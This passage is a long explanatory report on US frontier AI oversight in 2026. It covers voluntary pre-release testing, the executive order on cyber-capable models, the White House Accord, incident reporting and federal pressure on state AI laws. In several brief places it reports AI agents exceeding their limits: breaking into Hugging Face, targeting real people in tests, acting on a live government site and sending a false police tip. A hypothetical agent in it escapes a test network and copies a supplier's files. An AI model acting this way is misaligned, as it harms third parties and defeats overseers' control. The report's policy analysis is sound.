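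The November remarks are compatible if "guardrails" means voluntary commitments or narrow rules that place little burden on companies. Trump has not said which guardrails he would accept, and his condition about China gives him a reason to reject almost any of them. But he now talks about risk as something to manage, whereas in September he dismissed the most serious risk.

Policy changed less than tone did. The two main steps of the autumn were the White House Accord on 29 September and the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, about a month before Trump said he didn't mind guardrails. The accord is voluntary, and the force can only advise. Neither gave any official the power to stop a release, and no such power followed the softer language of November.

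The change in tone could still have an effect, because officials who want more oversight need Trump's approval. A task force can more easily propose specific safeguards to a president who has accepted guardrails in principle than to one who calls the danger a hoax. Jay Clayton's group has until about the start of February 2027 to write a proposal.

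## Who checks a frontier model before release?

The company that built the model checks it, and the federal government often does too, if the company agrees. No federal law requires a government check. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has agreements with five developers that let it test their models before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second voluntary process for models unusually good at hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, decides how capable a model must be to qualify for that process. The government has classified some of the rules and kept the rest unpublished, so the public knows them mainly from the text of the order and from leaks.

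### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Musk's AI company was then called. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

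Under these agreements, a developer often gives CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The public version might refuse to write an attack program, and testers then couldn't tell whether it was able to write one. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some tests can happen in classified settings. CAISI can also test a model after its release.

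By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Companies are cooperating, but it is unclear what the tests changed, because NIST mentions "voluntary product improvements" without naming any. The centre was also already having trouble keeping a director. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that before Chris Fall took over, the administration had reportedly pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after four days in the job.

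### The draft that Trump shelved in May

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May. The White House had invited the leaders of five AI companies, and some executives were already flying in when he cancelled the signing.

The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks called the president that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly passed on an industry fear that a voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also lobbied against the draft, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and didn't want to get in the way of the American lead.

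The fear had some basis, because officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", and the FDA must approve new drugs before anyone can sell them. But the draft explicitly did not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance. Days earlier, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from the MAGA movement had urged him to make testing compulsory.

The order that Trump signed twelve days later was nearly identical to the leaked draft (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The most visible change was that the maximum length of a review fell from 90 days to 30. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, had pointed to a three-month period in which developers released six models. At that pace, the government would have about six models to examine at any one time if reviews took the full 90 days, and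 about two if they took 30.

### How the review works

The White House order sets out the process in outline:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", which would include finding a flaw in a program and using it to break in. The NSA's director sets the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, Kratsios and the head of CISA. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
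2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building reaches the threshold.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who receive the model early. A bank or a power company, for example, could use it to find and fix its own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.
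5. The developer decides when to release the model more widely.

The 30-day period is a maximum and ends when the trusted partners get the model, so ordinary customers may wait longer. The tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not reach the order's threshold, although CAISI could still examine it under its own agreement with the developer.

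A model cannot fail this review, because the order sets no condition that a covered model must meet before release. The threshold measures how well a model can hack, not how well its developer has controlled it. Officials alarmed by a result can ask the developer to delay release or add safeguards, but the order gives them no power to require either.

In return for taking part, the company learns whether its model is covered, sees the government's assessment when officials think that appropriate, and helps decide who gets early access. It does not receive a licence or protection from lawsuits, and the order gives it no rights it could enforce in court.

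A company that refuses to take part faces no penalty under the order. However, Breaking Defense (2026) observed that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, and the agency could presumably test any model it can use as an ordinary customer. The government can also put pressure on a developer through any federal contracts it holds and through export controls, which Commerce used against Anthropic ten days after the signing.

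The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that classification may also let the government widen or narrow the review without public notice or consultation.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to turn this outline into a working framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the companies there agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

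People briefed on those meetings told reporters some of the contents. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a model is covered if it is closed (its developer does not let others download it), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and the latter may cover more than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access.

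Limits on employees are a useful addition because companies often use a new model internally before selling it, and few earlier proposals covered that use. But officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, so the limits would take effect late. In July, OpenAI agents running partly on an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A review in the last month before launch would probably have come too late to prevent that.

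The framework leaves out open models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. This is odd on safety grounds, because a check before release matters more for an open model. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it later, but cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The case for the exemption is mostly about competition. American open models are trying to catch up with closed ones, and the Chinese developers who worry Washington most would be unlikely to volunteer for review anyway. But some open developers told Nolan that the exemption could hurt them if customers come to prefer models that seem to have government approval. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as *A secret AI review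 framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported.

The test questions should stay secret because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an adversary could learn what the NSA looks for. These reasons apply less to the rest of the framework, such as who reviews a model, how long officials have and who counts as a trusted partner. The order classifies the benchmarking but not these procedures. On the day of the August meeting, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said he hoped for a national framework with defined criteria and timelines, while Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) quoted both. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill for civilian oversight of frontier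 AI, wanted the work moved out of the national security agencies so that people could question it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

### Which models the government has reviewed

Curi's sources said that by early October the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in a process managed within the Commerce Department. The sources did not name the models, and the results are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review led a company to change a model. Delays and restrictions are better documented, though only some of them came from the government.

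| Model | Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Anthropic withdrew both for all users, days after release | Commerce restricted foreign access; Anthropic then cut off everyone |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | June | OpenAI began with a preview for a few partners | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| OpenAI's Astra | September | OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first | OpenAI |
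| An unreleased Anthropic model | November | Anthropic delayed release by six weeks | Anthropic |

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of the government slowing a model's release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) traced the request to conversations with the national cyber director's office and Kratsios's office. Earlier that month, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported that OpenAI had said it would comply with the new order. But the order describes choosing trusted partners in collaboration with the developer, and government approval of each customer goes well beyond that. The restrictions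 ended soon afterwards without a public explanation.

The two later decisions appear to have been the companies' own. OpenAI said Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would hold back its newest model and limit employees' use of it, because without stronger safeguards criminals could misuse it or it might take unauthorised actions such as hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay in January. Amodei also suggested that Congress could let CAISI determine when a pause in training is warranted.

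Companies also choose their outside testers. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture the kind of access its employees have, and the White House Accord relies on audits that companies commission. But foreign governments may be losing access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was Anthropic's second such refusal in a month. The institute publishes some of its findings, so outsiders also lose information when it is refused access. In the summer, it disclosed that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model had targeted real people and organisations during its tests.

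### Has the hands-off approach ended?

Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) described the June order as a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier approach. That description fits a comparison with early 2025, when staff cuts threatened the government's only frontier testing body. Less has changed since 2024, because voluntary testing began under Biden and Trump's order did not restore the reporting duty.

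Frazier and Rozenshtein published their essay on 26 May, when the draft seemed dead, and they saw something closer to government by informal request. They argued that the draft was about as mild as a response to frontier AI could be, yet a few calls had stopped it. Voluntary review, in their view, had become "the ceiling" of the administration's policy instead of the floor. They accepted that a review would delay launches and could let officials favour some firms when choosing trusted partners. But they thought it would be worse for the government to get access through back channels, on terms that vary from case to case, and then overreact in a panic when something goes wrong. According to his author note at Lawfare, Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic, which has an interest in how these rules develop.

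Events soon supported part of their argument. Seventeen days after the essay appeared, Commerce sent Anthropic the confidential export letter. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, wrote that the letter was apparently prompted by a concern about a way around Fable's safeguards and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The request to OpenAI followed within two weeks. Trump had signed the order by then, but officials were still improvising, though the framework was not due until August. The delays at OpenAI in September and Anthropic in November seem to have been voluntary. This may mean that the framework has made the government's requests more orderly, or that officials now make them privately.

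Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from the same secrecy. He calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The GPT-5.6 preview is his best evidence, because a company that needs an official's approval for each customer is in much the same position as one that needs a licence, but with no published criteria and no obvious way to appeal. Senator Sanders, by contrast, said the order does almost nothing to protect Americans. Both complaints can be true, because the order does not oblige a reckless developer to do anything, while a cautious one that wants good relations with Washington may find it hard to refuse officials' requests.

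The government now learns more about unreleased models than it did in 2025, but it has not published a rule for what should follow an alarming result. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) called the June interventions "vibe policymaking". He noted that the flaw reportedly behind the Fable restriction also existed in weaker models that had been public since October 2025. He proposes a scale that rates each risk's severity and ties each level to a set response, so that companies know in advance what will follow a bad result.

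### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The recent case that most favours voluntary cooperation began with companies' own testing, not a government test. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The findings do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

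The private warning gave officials time to prepare a response, but the first public announcements went badly. On 2 December the NSA called for immediately speeding up the move to the new standards, citing disclosures from AI companies. The same day, it issued a separate statement with CISA and the White House cyber office saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. The companies and the government coordinated their statements on 5 December partly to avoid a repeat.

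This was also a relatively easy case for disclosure, because Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the same cryptography as everyone else and did not have to give up a product to tell the government. A company that found a serious flaw in a profitable model just before launch would have more reason to keep quiet. Outsiders cannot check how quickly the two companies acted, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, along with their methods. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, responded that it was critical for such companies to act responsibly, as they had committed to in the White House Accord.

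## What did the companies promise in the White House Accord?

The commitments Clayton was referring to are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. They agreed to check their own frontier models through four layers of controls and audits, and to meet regularly to set standards. No law obliges them to keep the agreement, and there is no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

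### The four layers

The text runs to fewer than 400 words, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes what a company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
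2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This closely resembles how large companies audit their accounts, except that accountants check a company's books against published standards, and a public board inspects the accountants of listed companies. The accord has no equivalent of the standards or the board. If a company's control is to read its agents' logs once a month, an auditor could confirm that someone reads them without asking whether once a month is often enough.

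The regular meetings are supposed to fill part of this gap by producing shared standards and best practices. The final paragraph adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but it sets no date or triggering event for doing so. The four layers also include no duty to delay a release after a bad audit.

### Who signed it, and who wrote it

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now SpaceXAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company because Sam Altman was giving the keynote at its developer conference that day. More than 30 people sat at the table, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), an AFP report. They included Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, but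 neither company signed. Microsoft is developing its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the first draft. *Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays Semafor and Politico reports that the idea came from his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles for the meeting with Trump and sent a draft to other executives. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

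In May, Zuckerberg lobbied against the draft order on government reviews of new models. Four months later he supplied the text of an arrangement in which companies hire the reviewers. Companies often help write voluntary codes, and few would sign one they disliked, but the administration could hardly have deferred more to them on who sets the safety standard.

Among the signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, and Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Sacks was more enthusiastic, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Eight days earlier, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States did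 not join them, nor did China, Russia, France or the UK.

### How it compares with the promises of 2023

Joe Biden had obtained a longer set of voluntary commitments in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia and seven others joined that September, and Apple in 2024. Musk's company never joined, so it is the only one of the accord's six signatories new to this kind of pledge.

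| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Test models before release for biological, chemical and cyber risks, and for societal harms such as bias | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Models acting on their own | Test for abilities such as self-replication and control of physical systems | Ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways |
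| Outside scrutiny | Use independent experts in testing; encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls |
| Board oversight | None | Independent committee receives all reports |
| Sharing information | Work towards sharing with other companies and governments | Regular meetings of the companies on standards |
| Stolen models | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | No separate promise |
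| Public reporting | Publish each major model's abilities, limits and risks | None |
| AI-generated media | Develop watermarks or similar labels for audio and images | None |
| Wider society | Research bias and privacy; use AI on problems such as disease and climate change | None |
| Link to law | Remain in effect until regulation covers the same issues | May make sense to codify later |

The accord's main advance is assigning responsibility. In 2023 the companies promised to test their models but did not say who inside each company would check the work or have to act on a bad result. The accord gives that job to a committee of directors. It also deals more directly with agents that break out of a test, which became a serious problem only after 2023.

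The largest loss from the earlier commitments is public reporting of what a new model can do and where it fails. The accord instead sends the auditor's findings to the company's board, and the company doesn't have to share them further. The older promises arguably still apply to the five companies that made them, since no federal regulation has replaced them, but the administration does not treat them as a standard.

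Compliance with the 2023 commitments was uneven. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores counted only public conduct, a company with a zero may have taken steps it didn't disclose. The accord makes this problem worse, because a company that complied with all four layers could look much the same from outside as one that complied with none.

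### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump put the Super Intelligence Force in charge of following up. The force has no statutory authority, so it cannot order a company to do anything. But its four leaders, Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor, have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's Federal Trade Commission, for example, is already investigating two of the signatories.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this started its 120-day period, which therefore ends on about 12 February 2027, or 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science and technology council. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses;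 and "model control and accountability".

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord, while Michael builds a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). According to the White House, the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. That fits an earlier Wall Street Journal report on the force's purpose, relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

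*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows the model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term. American stockbrokers belong to a private body that writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. But federal law requires most brokers to join, and the SEC supervises the body. Without a similar law for AI, a company facing a fine could leave the organisation.

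#### Reporting incidents

In early October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when it was supposed to use a practice form. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) identifies this as the incident that prompted the force's first action, which came before its first meeting. The force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action."

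On 16 October three agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for such cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that their central term, a "super intelligence control incident", means an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It does not count if an attacker steered the agent, for instance by hiding instructions on a web page. The agencies also want to hear about near-misses, because a fault that almost causes harm several times may be easier to fix before it does.

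This is a useful first step, because nobody can count events or tell whether a safeguard is working until companies and officials describe events in the same way. However, Hoefer notes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help someone suing or prosecuting the company. A company with good lawyers may therefore report less than the government needs.

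#### Progress since October

In November the force recommended some legal relief, mainly for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) describes a proposal that agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report vulnerabilities and incidents voluntarily and in good faith. Similarly, a White House memo dated 7 December tells agencies to spend the next year encouraging voluntary reports and proposing ways to reduce the resulting liability, according to Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (2026). Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report.

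The accord gained its first deadlines on 3 December, when the force's leaders and company leaders agreed on dates for four of its central goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports one of these deadlines, which is for companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The dates address the early complaint that the accord had no timeline. They are no more binding than the accord, but a missed date is easy to see, and the force will still be writing its report when the auditor deadline passes.

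### What would happen after a breach?

A hypothetical case shows how these promises work together. Suppose one of the six companies is testing an unreleased AI agent on software repairs. The test network is supposed to be cut off from the internet, but an engineer has left a connection open. Without being told to, the agent finds a password online, logs in to a server owned by a firm that supplies hospitals, and copies some files that might help with its task.

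If a company's controls fail under the accord, its internal team should establish why, the external auditor should consider what the failure shows about the controls, and the board committee should see that the company repairs them. The process ends there, and none of the four layers requires the company to tell the supplier, the government or the public.

In its October statement, the force goes further by demanding immediate disclosure, but no statute backs the demand. Under the agencies' guidance, which is also voluntary, the event would be classified as a control incident, and the company should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before restarting. A company can report only what it has noticed, and earlier in 2026 Anthropic took about two months to detect that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

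The supplier, as the victim, may have firmer reporting duties than the developer. If the files contain patient records, federal health privacy law may require the supplier to notify the hospitals. If the supplier is a listed company, it must tell investors about the breach if it is important enough to them. Some states impose reporting duties on AI developers, but there is no general federal duty.

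Several officials could act, though none of them under the accord:

- Prosecutors could look at the federal hacking statute, but it generally requires someone to have entered a computer intentionally. That would be hard to prove when the company was trying to keep its agent inside.
- The Federal Trade Commission could argue that the company deceived customers by publicly promising controls it didn't have. A first case of this kind usually ends in an order to behave better, with fines only if the company later violates the order.
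- The Commerce Department could restrict foreign access to the model, as it did to Anthropic's in June, and the Pentagon could reconsider its contracts.

The supplier could also sue for negligence if it could prove a loss. The company could therefore face consequences, but they would depend on which officials chose to act and how much damage the agent did, so two companies with equally poor controls could fare very differently. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted by New Vision, asked who would punish companies that ignored the accord's principles, and said that an audit would not stop such incidents. But he also thought that a company could not simply ignore a voluntary code while calls for regulation were growing.

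### Does securities law give the audits force?

Kupor answers Barbry's question differently, arguing that audits reported to boards carry serious consequences under securities law. His argument has some merit, because a written warning makes it much harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know.

Federal law forbids a company to mislead investors about facts that matter to them, and an internal warning can count against a company accused of doing so. In 2018, Google's parent, Alphabet, found a flaw that had exposed users' data on its Google+ social network, and executives received an internal memo warning about the consequences of disclosure. Alphabet kept quiet about the flaw and told investors in its filings that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the resulting lawsuit go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it.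 An AI company would take a similar risk if it told investors that its controls worked after its auditor had found them broken.

The argument is weaker if the company says nothing. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence violates the main antifraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading. Since 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But that rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so in the hypothetical case it would apply more naturally to the hospital supplier than to the developer whose agent broke in.

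Securities law also covers the companies unevenly. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are publicly listed and must report regularly. Anthropic filed for a public offering in October, and in an earlier leaked version of its prospectus it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI is private, and Altman has said that it will delay its offering until it can "make confident safety decisions". SpaceXAI is part of SpaceX, so any duty to investors falls on the parent company. The ban on fraud also covers private share sales, but private companies generally don't have to publish the quarterly reports that would reveal a misleading statement.

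Kupor might do better to rely on state corporate law. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk or who ignored clear warnings. Boeing's shareholders sued over the 737 MAX, and the directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The accord would make such suits easier to bring against an AI company's directors, because safety reports would go to a named committee.

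Securities law and corporate law both protect shareholders, though, and they usually apply after the harm has occurred. An AI agent could break into a small clinic's records without affecting its developer's share price, which would leave investors little to sue over. A controlling shareholder can also make independent review harder. Zuckerberg, for example, holds most of the votes at Meta, so the directors on its independent committee would owe their seats to the person whose decisions they review. Neither kind of law requires a company to hire an AI safety auditor.

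## What can Congress and the states do?

Congress could settle most of the questions that the accord and the voluntary reviews leave open, because a statute can bind companies. It has not passed one on the safety of frontier models, but a few states have. Without a federal statute, these state laws are the main binding rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The administration has therefore tried to stop the states, first through Congress and then through the courts and federal grants.

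Congress can displace state law with federal law, which is called preemption. It can set a floor, as it does with the minimum wage, and leave states free to demand more. It can also set a ceiling that states may not exceed, as it did when it deregulated airlines in 1978 and barred states from regulating fares. Most of the argument over AI is about which of these Congress should set, and whether it should restrain the states before it has written any federal rule to replace theirs.

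### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill offered no federal safety rule in exchange. Forty state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, a commentary from the privacy group EPIC. Colorado's attorney general was among them, although the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported the moratorium.

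Senate Republicans tried to soften the plan. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) describes the later versions, which put broadband money at risk only in states that accepted a share of an extra $500 million. In the last revision, the senators also tried to exempt laws on children's safety online. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Opposition was weaker than that vote suggests, because Ted Cruz of Texas and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed. Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and gave up in early December.

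### The order of 11 December 2025

Days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, and this one did not try to. Instead, Trump told several agencies to put pressure on the states, as the text of the White House order sets out:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
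- The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- Commerce would make the listed states ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain when a state law forces companies to deceive customers.

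Sacks and Kratsios were also to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft had to exempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. Bullock, of the think tank LawAI, points out that these exemptions limit only the draft law and do not protect a state from a lawsuit or from losing a grant.

A leaked draft of the order criticised California's frontier safety law by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". The milder version Trump signed named only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, or unfair treatment by software that helps make decisions such as who gets a mortgage.

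#### The legal limits

Bullock expected most of the legal arguments behind the order to fail. The first relies on the Constitution's commerce clause, which courts have read as limiting states' power to burden interstate trade even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a Californian rule on pork that mostly affected farms outside the state. After *Ross*, a state law generally survives this kind of challenge unless it favours the state's own businesses, and California's AI safety law treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike.

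Supporters of the argument prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a law if its burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. That case was about where Arizona cantaloupes had to be packed, and the justices noted that the law was not a safety law. To strike down a safety law under this test, a court would have to decide that the state legislature was wrong about whether the law made anyone safer, which judges are usually reluctant to do.

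A second argument is that existing federal regulations already displace state laws. This argument is weak because the administration has kept federal rules few, leaving little for state laws to conflict with. The Federal Communications Commission could try to write a rule, but its statute covers telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption but thought that attempt "highly unlikely" to succeed. The argument about deception is also weak, because Colorado's law forbade only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require a model to give a false answer.

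The threat to funding is stronger. About $21 billion of the $42.45 billion broadband programme, the part not needed to build networks, was at stake. States could argue that Congress set the formula for sharing out the money and never mentioned AI. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island accepted a similar argument when it stopped the Transportation Department from tying its grants to immigration enforcement. But the broadband statute makes the agency's decisions unusually hard to challenge, and a state that eventually won might wait years for its money. Small rural states are also more vulnerable to the threat than California because they need broadband grants much more.

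#### What followed

The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026, according to a post on the legal site LexBlog. Commerce missed its March deadline and still had not published its list when the law firm Jenner & Block's newsletter *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) appeared in May. The delay mattered because the broadband penalty depends on the list.

The first court action came on 24 April, when the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a lawsuit that Musk's xAI had filed against Colorado two weeks earlier. The department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting algorithms meant to increase diversity. It did not rely on interstate commerce or on federal regulations. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado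 AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI regulation.

Three days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the law at both parties' request. Colorado's legislature then replaced it, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to the legal news site LawFuel. Polis signed the narrower law on 14 May. It drops the old category of "high-risk" AI and gives people information and rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

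This is the administration's clearest success against a state, but the law was an easy target because Polis had criticised it since signing it and legislators had already postponed it once. The lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that had already begun.

In August the department again supported xAI, against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department cited the December order in its filing and objected that the ban would cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. A judge denied xAI's request to block the law, which took effect on 1 August. The filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

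In both cases a company sued first and the government followed. By mid-June the White House had given no sign that it had withheld any of the money, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The report also found no sign that the government had gone to court against a state AI law, which is true only if joining xAI's case in Colorado doesn't count.

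### What the states did anyway

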